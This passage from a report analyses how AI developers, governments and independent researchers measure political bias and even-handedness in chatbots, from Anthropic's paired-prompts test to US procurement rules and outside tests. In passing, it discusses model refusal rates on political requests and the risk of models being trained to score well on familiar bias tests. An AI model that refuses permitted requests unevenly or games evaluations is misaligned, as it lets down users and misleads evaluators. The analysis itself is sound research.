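| GPT-5 | No | 89% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic regards the top four models as about equally even-handed. The three-point gap between Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 amounts to about 40 of the 1,350 pairs, and scores would change slightly in a repeat run because the models would generate new responses. GPT-5's lower score is harder to interpret because Anthropic ran it without a system prompt, and Anthropic found in its own work that system prompts can change even-handedness appreciably. GPT-5 might have scored higher with one, but Gemini scored highest without one.

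The columns also measure different things. Gemini scored highest on even-handedness and Llama lowest, but Gemini acknowledged opposing views less often than Llama did. A model can score well on even-handedness by writing a wholly one-sided essay for each side, as long as the two essays are equally good.

### How opposite stances can earn the same score

Suppose we test three models on a proposed law that would make health insurance compulsory. When forced to choose, Model A backs the law 95 per cent of the time, Model B 50 per cent and Model C 5 per cent. We then ask each model for a persuasive essay in favour of the law and another against it. All three write well and have learned to help both sides, so each passes by producing two essays that are equally long, well supported and persuasive. If they do as well on every other pair of essays, they all score 100 per cent, even though A and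 C would nearly always choose opposite sides on this law.

Let p be the probability that a model supports the law in a forced choice, and let q₁ and q₂ be the quality of its essays for and against it. The model's stance is p. Its even-handedness depends on the gap between q₁ and q₂, which can be zero at any value of p.

A poor score is also ambiguous. A model might choose the law exactly half the time and still write a better essay for it than against it, because its training data contained more good arguments on that side. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in the training collections that Ceron and colleagues sampled, so some models could well have been trained on more arguments for one side.

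A model that hasn't been trained for even-handedness may well write better essays for the side it favors, because it would have learned that side's best arguments from the same text that gave it its stance. An uneven pair of essays would then be some evidence of a stance. But if a developer rewards equal treatment, the training directly evens out the quality of the essays, and they are no longer evidence of the model's stance, whether or not that stance has changed.

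Direct questions about what the model would support come closest to asking for its stance, but the neutrality norm also applies most clearly to them. A model can pass as even-handed on those pairs by setting out the arguments and declining to take sides, whichever way the user asks.

Models can depart from political neutrality when told to choose. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on a study by the research studio Convovo, which told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races, without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97 per cent of its answers, and Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92 per cent. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

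Even if that is true, ChatGPT could decline to recommend candidates while the underlying model still favoured one party. A better objection is that both models searched the web before answering, so the pages they found may account for some of the difference.

### OpenAI's and Meta's measures

OpenAI built its test around the ways people phrase political questions. It wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics from party platforms and cultural debates. For each topic, one question is neutral, one is mildly liberal, one is mildly conservative, and two are emotionally charged, one liberal and one conservative. On immigration, for example, the charged liberal question assumes that border enforcement is racist, and the charged conservative one assumes that the country is being invaded.

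A grader, in this case GPT-5 thinking, checks the answers for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political framing
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate and the user has not asked for a single side
- refusing political questions without a valid reason.

Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores OpenAI reported for its older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors, which would be a drop of 0.03 to 0.04 from those starting points. The size of that drop may understate the improvement, because even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. If the best achievable score were 0.05, a fall from 0.107 to 0.075 would remove more than half of the avoidable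 bias.

Much of this training and testing concerns whether a model follows the norm of neutrality. When OpenAI's models showed bias, one of the most common forms was presenting a political view as their own instead of attributing it to a source. A model could do better on that measure by writing "supporters argue" instead of "I think" before the same opinion. It could still lose marks for one-sided coverage if it left out the other side. But a model that attributed political views to sources and covered both sides would do well on both measures, whatever its own stance.

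OpenAI found that charged liberal questions pulled answers away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did, across model families. If the models had no lean, equally charged questions from either side should have equal effects. We would expect this asymmetry if the models still had a left-leaning stance that the neutrality norm usually hid but that showed when the user pushed in the same direction. But the liberal questions may also have been more provocative or more persuasively written, or the models may have seen more text in which someone agrees with such questions. OpenAI could narrow this down by having people from both parties rate how charged the questions are and comparing questions with equal ratings.

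OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all responses show any sign of political bias. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare. If one response in 1,000 answered such a question, for example, 0.01 per cent of all responses would equal a tenth of the responses to those questions.

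Such a figure could depend heavily on when Anthropic takes its sample. In one week before the 2026 midterms, 0.51 per cent of US conversations on Claude.ai were specifically about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). The share on Election Day was more than 5 per cent, according to the company's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

People asked Claude whom or what to vote for even less often, in about 0.01 per cent of US conversations in the earlier sample. A model could therefore strongly prefer one party without much effect on averages across all its conversations. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures, where fewer voters already have a view.

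Meta published results without describing its test in detail. It reports that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 per cent of requests on debated political and social topics, down from 7 per cent for Llama 3.3. Unequal refusals, presumably cases where the model helped one side but not the other, fell below 1 per cent. Llama 4 also gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, at a rate comparable to Grok's. Only this last result concerns the direction of the answers. The halving could mean that some stances became weaker, or only that the model expressed them less often or less forcefully.

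The refusal figures are very different on Anthropic's test, where Llama 4 refused 9 per cent of requests, more than any other model tested. The two companies used different questions, so both results can be correct, but neither is a general refusal rate for Llama 4. Fewer refusals may also not always be better. In Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), Jesse Dodge of the Allen Institute for AI calls refusals an important part of making a model usable and wonders why Meta would advertise having fewer. For neutrality, the difference in refusals between the two political sides matters more than the total, since a model that declines a tenth of requests from each side favours neither.

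### When models grade models

Anthropic and OpenAI each used one of their own models to judge their products. A grader with a political lean may rate responses that share its lean as neutral. For example, if Claude writes a slightly stronger essay for the left than for the right and grades the two with the same lean, it may rate them as balanced.

Anthropic says the choice of grader made little difference. It regraded part of the test with Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 on whether a pair was even-handed 94 per cent of the time, and with GPT-5 92 per cent of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85 per cent of the time. The overall even-handedness scores that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave each model had a correlation of 0.86. OpenAI checked its grader against its reference answers as it refined the grading instructions.

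The graders' 92 per cent agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs pass. The six even-handedness scores average about 90 per cent, and two graders who each passed 90 per cent of pairs at random would agree on 82 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement of 92 per cent is therefore a little over half of the way from chance to perfect agreement ((0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82)). This assumes that both graders passed about nine pairs in ten, which may not be exactly right for the pairs that GPT-5 graded. The correlation of 0.86 is also based on very few models.

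Agreement between models is a weaker check if models from different companies share a political lean, because they may also share blind spots about what balance looks like. Claude and GPT-5 would then agree on the same mistakes. Anthropic correctly presents the lower agreement among humans as a sign that models are more consistent. But if people disagree because a conservative notices a slight that a liberal misses, replacing them with a panel of like-minded models would lose that information.

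The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compares GPT-5's grades on 250 prompts with Claude's and reports one substantial disagreement, over the even-handedness of Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of Llama's responses that Claude failed. In some of these pairs, Llama sounded helpful and neutral in one response but wrote only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, instead of doing what the user had asked. In others, both responses were helpful but one was clearly better argued.

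The two graders applied somewhat different ideas of neutrality despite having the same written criteria. GPT-5 was more likely to accept an answer that avoided taking sides, while Claude put more weight on whether answers helped both sides equally. Llama 4's 66 per cent is low by Claude's standard. Claude's grading unsurprisingly favours Anthropic's definition of even-handedness, since Anthropic trains Claude to meet it.

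Outsiders can run Anthropic's test themselves, because the company released the prompts and grading instructions, or they can design their own. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run news site, put 36 pairs of mirror-image requests to two Claude models and used a judge from outside Anthropic. The judge found the models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. This gives no sign that Claude's good scores depended on using a Claude grader, but the sample is so small that even a perfect 36 out of 36 is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 90 per cent.

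People can also judge the answers. Harrison (2025) reports on a study by Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how popular models discussed contentious topics. Agreement between people of opposing parties is a better check than agreement between models that may lean the same way, although the study measured perceived slant rather than even-handedness and came before the tests described here.

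### What the 2026 scores add

Anthropic has continued to publish Paired Prompts results in its *system cards*, the reports it releases with new models. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5, tested with the system prompt in place, scored within about a percentage point of two earlier models on even-handedness. Sonnet 5 mentioned opposing perspectives nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had changed how it handled answers in unusual formats, which slightly altered the scores of older models, so very small differences between scores in different system cards mean little.

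The July system card, for Claude Opus 5, is more informative because it also reports results without the system prompt. Anthropic found the largest improvement over the previous model, Opus 4.8, in those results. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent without a system prompt, compared with 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5. On 1,350 pairs, that would mean about 23 failures instead of about 69. Refusals also fell, from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. The system prompt cannot account for these gains, so training must have changed the models.

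The models came to serve each side more evenly. Opus 5 improved mainly on tasks that ask for advocacy, such as persuasive essays. Opus 4.8 had been more likely to treat one side more fully or to attach disclaimers to only one of the two answers. Mythos 5.1 improved on humorous stories that argue a political position and on requests to convince the user of one. In all these tasks, the user has already chosen the position and the model only has to argue for it. Opus 4.8's one-sided disclaimers may have reflected a political stance that Opus 5 no longer has. But Opus 5 may equally have learned only to add disclaimers to both answers or to neither.

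By October, according to The Stochastic Parrot, Anthropic was reporting scores of 99 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. With so few failures left, the test can barely distinguish one new model from another. Anthropic also says that it both trains and evaluates Claude for even-handedness, and OpenAI says that it built its own evaluation to test and train its models. Training for the quality being tested makes a high score less informative, even if neither company trains on the exact test questions.

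The scores give some evidence that the norm of neutrality, rather than any political position, runs deep in the sense that Slocum and colleagues measured. Claude did well across 150 topics and nine kinds of task, which suggests that its even-handedness generalises fairly well. OpenAI's charged questions put some pressure on its models' neutrality, and GPT-5 stayed more neutral than the older models did. But Anthropic's test does not challenge the model's answers, and neither company reports examining its models' internals for political positions.

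A well-trained norm also makes the stance harder to measure. Suppose that before training, a model answers 100 forced-choice policy questions and takes the left-leaning option in 80 of them. After training, it declines to answer 70 and takes the left-leaning option in 24 of the remaining 30. It still chooses the left-leaning option 80 per cent of the time when it answers, but the number of left-leaning answers has fallen from 80 to 24. A study that counts refusals as neutral answers would report a large move towards the centre, when the training might only have taught the model to answer less often.

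## What governments require and what their pressure can reveal

Since July 2025, the US government has demanded political neutrality in the language models it buys. Many developers face this demand at about the same time, so their responses might show how easily models' stances change. Whether they do depends on what developers must change, which is less than the rules' titles suggest.

### What the executive order forbids

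On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers have followed two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

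The neutrality principle also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user's prompt calls for those judgments or they are otherwise readily accessible to the user.

The government argues that it needs reliable answers and should not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to a social agenda. The White House cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images, and another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of people of other races. It accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI products, and defends the order as a decision about what the government itself buys. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who helped design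 the order, told reporters that contracts would hold models to a standard of truthfulness.

A rule about intention fits the altered popes, because the White House blames them on training that put DEI ahead of accuracy. The left lean that researchers find on questionnaires may have a different origin. If a model comes to favour stricter gun control because it was trained on web text that leans left, nobody has intentionally encoded that stance. The requirement that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" might still cover it, although the order forbids such tools to "manipulate" responses, which also suggests intent. It is unclear what the order means for a developer who measures an inherited lean and releases the model anyway.

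Under the order's exception, vendors can meet its demand for transparency about ideological judgments by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. A model could therefore keep a left-leaning stance on gun control without its developer breaking the rule on encoding, if the stance was unintentional or disclosed.

### How agencies turned the order into contract terms

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued its instructions on December 11, 2025, as memorandum M-26-04. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies to request four things from anyone selling a language model:

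- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more information can ask about system prompts, content filters and the training steps that affect accuracy. It can also ask for the vendor's own bias evaluations and their methods. Vought's example of a method is testing pairs of prompts on political topics, which is how Anthropic tests Claude.

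Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to write these requirements into their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy issued instructions to its contracting officers, *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), on May 8. Vought exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the memo does not require independent evaluation, so vendors may in effect evaluate their own models. A company can tune a model to do well on a familiar benchmark without fixing how it behaves elsewhere. Agencies also have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most large developers already had contracts. xAI, for example, had signed an 18-month deal in September 2025 to supply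 its Grok model for $0.42 per agency. Hickok's organisation had told OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, but the administration kept expanding its use.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, first proposed a stricter rule. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have banned intentionally encoding partisan judgments, even if they were disclosed. It would also have let GSA test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" with benchmarks the agency did not have to reveal. Keeping the benchmarks secret would partly answer Hickok, since a developer can't easily train for a test it has never seen, but outside researchers could not tell what the test had measured.

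Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes how GSA substantially revised the draft in June after industry pushed back, but the objections continued. *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), from the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒, reports that the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called the terms hard to implement and said their vague standards exposed contractors to legal and financial risk. The alliance also argued that perfect accuracy is impossible because language models give probabilistic answers, and asked GSA to require only "commercially reasonable efforts".

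The complaint about vagueness is fair, because neither the order nor the memo defines a partisan judgment or sets a score that a model has to reach. The point about probability is weaker, because a vendor that can't guarantee any single answer, given the randomness, can still promise a rate. If a vendor promised that a model would volunteer political opinions in at most 2 per cent of its answers, an agency could ask it 1,000 questions and expect no more than about 20 such answers. A model within that limit would produce 35 or more in well under 1 per cent of such tests.

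GSA gave way on much of this in the version it issued around October 1, which took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the new version drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments and instead requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. Most of what remains is the truth-seeking principle. Neutrality remains mainly in GSA's right to test for bias and unsolicited ideological content, and in contractors' duty to report within seven days any change that materially increases bias.

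The Pentagon kept more of the original language. In a January 2026 strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objective answers. In the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Mark Dalton, the institute's technology policy director, asks what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions. The department's purchasing guidance followed on October 20. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the guidance makes compliance with the White House directives mandatory and gives each part of the department template wording it can adapt to enforce both principles. A developer can now face a neutrality requirement from the Pentagon that GSA has dropped.

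### The proposal for consumer products

All of these rules concern what the government buys. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed a theory that would also reach ordinary chatbots. It published the proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in July 2026 and took comments until the end of that month. It does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

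The FTC reasons that consumers expect AI systems to aim at accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its system towards an ideological goal deceives them. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC is targeting intentional steering and generally treats errors due to technical limits differently. Disclosure can protect a company only if it is prominent, rather than buried in the terms of service. Like the executive order, the proposed policy seems largely not to cover a political lean that a model picked up from its data without anyone intending it.

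The FTC's examples of possible deception include changing a model's outputs in response to political or public pressure. Read literally, this example could cover a company that quietly moved its model to the right to please the White House.

The FTC's proposed statement drew more than 300 comments, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. America First Legal, a conservative group, urged the FTC to adopt it in full, arguing that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to take overwhelmingly liberal positions. Most commenters were critical, and many worried that this or a later administration could use the policy to push models towards its own views. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, called the proposal unconstitutional and vague enough to invite improper pressure on developers.

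### Government pressure as an experiment

The order could help in studying models' values because a large customer like the government might persuade a dozen rival companies to change their models' politics in the same year, which no researcher could do. Researchers could then compare the models' stances before and after July 2025 to see which stances changed.

Measuring the order's effect is difficult because it requires a comparison group. Suppose that models from companies selling to the US government took the left-leaning option in 75 per cent of forced choices before the order and 60 per cent after it. Some of that fall might have happened without the order. If models from companies that didn't sell to the government fell from 72 to 64 per cent over the same period, the order could explain at most 7 of the 15 points, and only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

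It is hard to find a comparison group of models unaffected by government pressure. Most leading American developers sell to the government, and the FTC's proposal threatens consumer products too. Chinese developers face other governments' rules. They may also train their models on the outputs of American chatbots, which could pass on some of those chatbots' political reticence.

Other things were changing at the same time. Meta announced its work on Llama 4's bias in April 2025, three months before the order, and Anthropic began its character training even earlier. Every new model also differed from its predecessor in data, size and training methods. The government applied pressure in stages, through an order, a memo, several drafts and a final clause. An analyst who can choose any of these dates as the start can probably find one after which stances seem to shift.

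The pressure also fell unevenly across companies. CyberScoop notes that Anthropic appears more than half a dozen times in the footnotes of the FTC's statement, often as an example of ideological bias, while the statement omits Elon Musk's public interventions in Grok's answers. Early in 2026, federal agencies received orders to stop using Anthropic's models because of a dispute over military use, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts. For a time, Anthropic therefore had less federal business to protect but more reason to worry about its standing with the government. Researchers could use these differences to check whether the companies under the most pressure changed their models most, but they would first need a measure of pressure that did not depend on how far each company's models already leaned.

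Comparisons within one company avoid some of these problems. If a developer trained one assistant before the order and another after it from the same base model, comparing the two would show how its post-training had changed, because the pretraining data would be the same. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison, because companies seldom release the base models behind their commercial chatbots.

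### Why agreement on neutral answers proves little

Suppose the pressure works, and by 2027 every leading model responds to a question about abortion by setting out both sides and declining to choose. This would not show that capable models converge on fairness, because we would expect them to agree under a shared rule whatever they would have done without it. Similarly, every driver in Britain keeps to the left because the law requires it, which doesn't show that good drivers naturally come to prefer that side.

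Such agreement would be a shared default, since a different demand would have produced different answers. The rules may lead models to share the details of the behaviour as well as its general aim. If several companies train their models to do well on paired prompts of the kind Vought suggests, the models may start to hedge, attribute opinions and phrase disclaimers in similar ways.

Government pressure also makes models finished before July 2025 more valuable as evidence, because they show what companies produced before the government, as a customer, asked for neutrality. Their developers' choices of data, raters and guidelines still influenced them, as such choices influence every model. But if those models agree on contested questions, the executive order cannot be the cause.

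### What a persistent lean would mean

The opposite result is just as hard to interpret. If a model still takes the left-leaning option in 80 per cent of forced choices a year after the order, its stances might have persisted or returned despite the developer's attempts to change them. To support that interpretation, we would need to know what training the developer tried, how much it used and what happened after each attempt.

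The developer may also have made little effort. The order accepts disclosure, and neither its ban on encoding judgments nor the FTC's theory clearly covers a lean that nobody intended. The direct penalties can be small too. Will reports that GSA capped a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a model after a termination for cause at 25 per cent of the affected order's value. On a $1 contract like the one OpenAI had until August 2026, the cap would be 25 cents. A company could still lose much more in future business or political favour, but it might protect both by publishing a good score on its own test.

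Or the developer may have successfully trained the model to follow a neutrality norm, which forced-choice questions do not measure. GSA can test whether a model adds ideological content that nobody asked for. A model that never volunteers an opinion could do well on such a test and still lean left when forced to choose.

The order's two principles may also conflict. If the leftward tilt that Fulay and colleagues found in truthfulness-trained reward models carries over to finished chatbots, training for truth-seeking could strengthen the lean that neutrality training is meant to remove. The two effects might cancel, leaving the model's overall lean almost unchanged. Researchers could separate them if they knew when each kind of training took place and had measured the model's stances after each stage. Vought's memo lets agencies ask vendors about training steps and bias evaluations, but it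 does not require anyone to publish the answers.

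## What independent tests found after the neutrality efforts

Journalists, think tanks and academics have also tested chatbots' politics. Their results are less flattering than the companies' own and often conflict with each other. Grok, for example, has scored left of centre in some tests and right of centre in others.

### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six models 30 political questions adapted from research at Dartmouth and Stanford. It limited answers to 30 words and recorded whether each contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* summarises the results.

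| Model | Developer | Only left-leaning arguments | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% | at most 30% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% | at most 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% | at most 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% | 93% |

The upper limits are the shares that remain after the left-only answers, and some of those remaining answers were right-only.

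Gab, a right-wing social media platform, says it built Arya on Christian values and conservative principles, and Elon Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. Yet both models gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones. GPT-5.5 gave just one right-only answer. The model backed higher taxes on the wealthy and argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades.

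The Decoder concludes that President Trump's push against "woke" AI has not changed the slant so far. One round of testing can't show that without an earlier one for comparison. The closest thing to an earlier round is the Dartmouth and Stanford study, which came out in May 2025, two months before the executive order.

### What American readers perceived

In *Measuring perceived slant in large language models through user evaluation* (2025), Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed pairs of answers to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 assessments of their slant. Respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left.

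Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that readers saw the strongest left slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. Their average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

Google therefore did well in both studies, while DeepSeek looked neutral to readers in 2025 but gave mostly left-only answers in 2026. Both the models and the scoring changed between the studies, so these results don't establish that DeepSeek moved left. The executive order can't have created Gemini's balance, since readers already saw Google's models as the most neutral before the order existed.

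Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed the models to take a neutral stance. The models then expressed more ambivalence, using words such as "complex" and "balance" more often, and readers perceived less slant. Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models.

An instruction doesn't change the model itself, so readers can perceive much less slant without any lasting change in the model's stances. Their perceptions therefore measure presentation well but are poor evidence of the model's underlying stances.

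### Two measures of consistency

Balanced-looking answers can still favour one side through their tone, choice of detail or willingness to help. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this *covert political bias* in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. The paper comes from the Center for AI Safety, which also produced the utility study by Mazeika and colleagues. The researchers matched 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded counterparts, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights. They asked models to describe each subject as good, bad, right or wrong, with five phrasings for each description, making 1,000 pairs of requests.

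*Sentiment consistency* measures whether a model frames both subjects the same way. A judge model, GPT-5.5 in the main results, reads the two answers together and looks for uneven use of 38 techniques, such as loaded words or caveats attached to only one side. It rates each pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias, and the final percentage averages these scores over all pairs.

*Helpfulness consistency* measures how fully the model does what the user asked. The judge rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful, and the percentage is again an average. Despite its name, the measure doesn't compare the two answers. If the ratings count as 0, 0.5 and 1, a model that helps with every left-coded request and refuses every right-coded one scores 50 per cent, the same as a model that partially helps with every request. Only the sentiment score could distinguish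 between these two models.

Phan and colleagues also reran the public version of Anthropic's Paired Prompts test.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness on Anthropic's public test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
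| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | not reported |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

Three of the models score about 90 per cent on Anthropic's test but only about 40 per cent on sentiment consistency. A model would score 50 per cent on sentiment consistency if every pair of its answers showed slight bias. All seven models scored below that, so the judge found more than slight bias on average in each. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a sweeping critique of Christianity on request but declined to attack Islam as a whole, offering criticism of particular laws and movements instead.

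A perfect sentiment score may not be a sensible target, though, because some of the pairs are poorly matched. One pairs systemic racism with rugged individualism. The first is an injustice and the second is an ideal, so a fair writer evaluating them would not describe both in the same tone.

Phan and colleagues also ran older models through the same test. On its two measures, a year of government pressure following the executive order did not make the leading models steadily more consistent. GPT-5 averaged 64.7 per cent across the two, compared with 40.4 for GPT-4o, which fits OpenAI's own report of less bias in its GPT-5 models. But GPT-5.2 fell to 43.0, and GPT-5.5 recovered only to 57.2. Google's average fell from 62.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 56.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI's rose from 50.5 for Grok 4 to 67.5 for Grok 4.1 Fast, then dropped to 48.4 for Grok 4.3. Of the four companies, only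 Anthropic improved on its mid-2025 model with its newest one, scoring 51.8 with Claude Opus 4.7 against 44.4 with Opus 4.1.

### Grok and Arya, the models meant to be different

Most developers say they want neutrality, so their models may still lean left only because the developers settled for balanced presentation. xAI and Gab wanted their models to differ politically from mainstream chatbots, so they had strong reason to change the underlying stances.

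Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes how xAI changed Grok in 2025. In July, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named birth rates below replacement level instead. The New York Times compared the May and July versions on a set of political questions and found that answers had moved right on more than half of them, especially on government and the economy.

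xAI also used the system prompt. One instruction told Grok that if a subjective political question forced a certain format or a partisan response, it could ignore those restrictions and pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan view. That would cover most political questionnaires, so Grok's answers to them may depend on whether this instruction was in place.

In late 2025, Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements and places people on an economic and a social axis. The Pew Research Center's typology quiz has 16 questions and sorts Americans into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The testers asked each question three times in new conversations, used the most common answer, and pressed a model up to five times if it refused to answer.

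Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since earlier research, but Pew's quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal". Arya was the most conservative model on both tests. It rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot gave both parties 50 or declined to answer. But Arya's answers varied between repeats on 42.5 per cent of the questions, and it sometimes garbled the answer options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree".

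Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, runs on the search engine Perplexity. It cited only a handful of mostly conservative outlets, yet scored left of centre on both quizzes. Brookings found little sign that anyone had fine-tuned it, so its lean is not evidence of whether political stances resist training.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used a very different method and put Grok to the right of centre. It had eight models act out 20 scenarios, such as a city installing AI cameras to stop muggings. Each scenario has four stages that press the model progressively harder to take a position. Three judge models, including the tested versions of Grok and Claude, then rated how strongly the answers showed ten traits, five liberal and five conservative. *PoliticsBench* combined the ratings into a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

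Seven models averaged between +25 and +39, and Grok 4.1 averaged −7.8. Grok's scores varied so much between scenarios that its average was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Khetan and Khetan also gave the judges a deliberately balanced answer as a check, and it scored +15.5, so zero is not neutral on this scale. Relative to the balanced answer, Grok was about 23 points to the right and Claude only 9 to the left.

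The scoring also mixes political views with tone. "Moral certainty" counts as conservative and "nuanced pragmatism" as liberal, so a blunt model scores further right than a cautious one that reaches the same conclusions. Out of 20, Grok scored 17.87 for moral certainty to Claude's 10.04, and 10.16 for nuanced pragmatism to Claude's 17.75. With the benchmark's weights, these two traits put Grok about 14.5 points to the right of Claude ((17.87 − 10.04) × 1.0 + (17.75 − 10.16) × 0.875). The full gap in the trait-by-trait results is 45.4 points, so about a third of it comes from how firmly Grok expresses itself.

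The rest of the gap has more to do with content. Grok opposed a $25 minimum wage, a carbon tax and a halfway house in the neighbourhood, while GPT supported all three. Claude also opposed that minimum wage and the halfway house, and no model supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools. Models with the same overall lean can therefore differ on particular issues, and a model that leans left on average can still take some conservative stances.

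Grok 4.3 also scored slightly right of centre when Phan and colleagues repeated *Utility Engineering*'s forced choices between policy proposals. Its score on the main left–right axis was +3.0, compared with −9.4 for a simulated Joe Biden and +9.5 for a simulated Mitt Romney. GPT-5.5 scored −8.0 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored −5.0. Claude sometimes refused to choose, and counting each refusal as an even split probably pulled its score towards the middle.

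The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a similar result from a Forum AI study that asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. However, Grok leaned left in the Post's test and Pew's quiz, and American readers in the 2025 study perceived a left slant in xAI's models.

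### Why the tests disagree

The Post's instructions are part of the explanation. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun of the Post's test on two of its models. With the original instructions, the results were similar to the Post's. The author then removed the 30-word limit, then the rest of the system prompt, and finally some of the questions, keeping only those where at least 30 per cent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.
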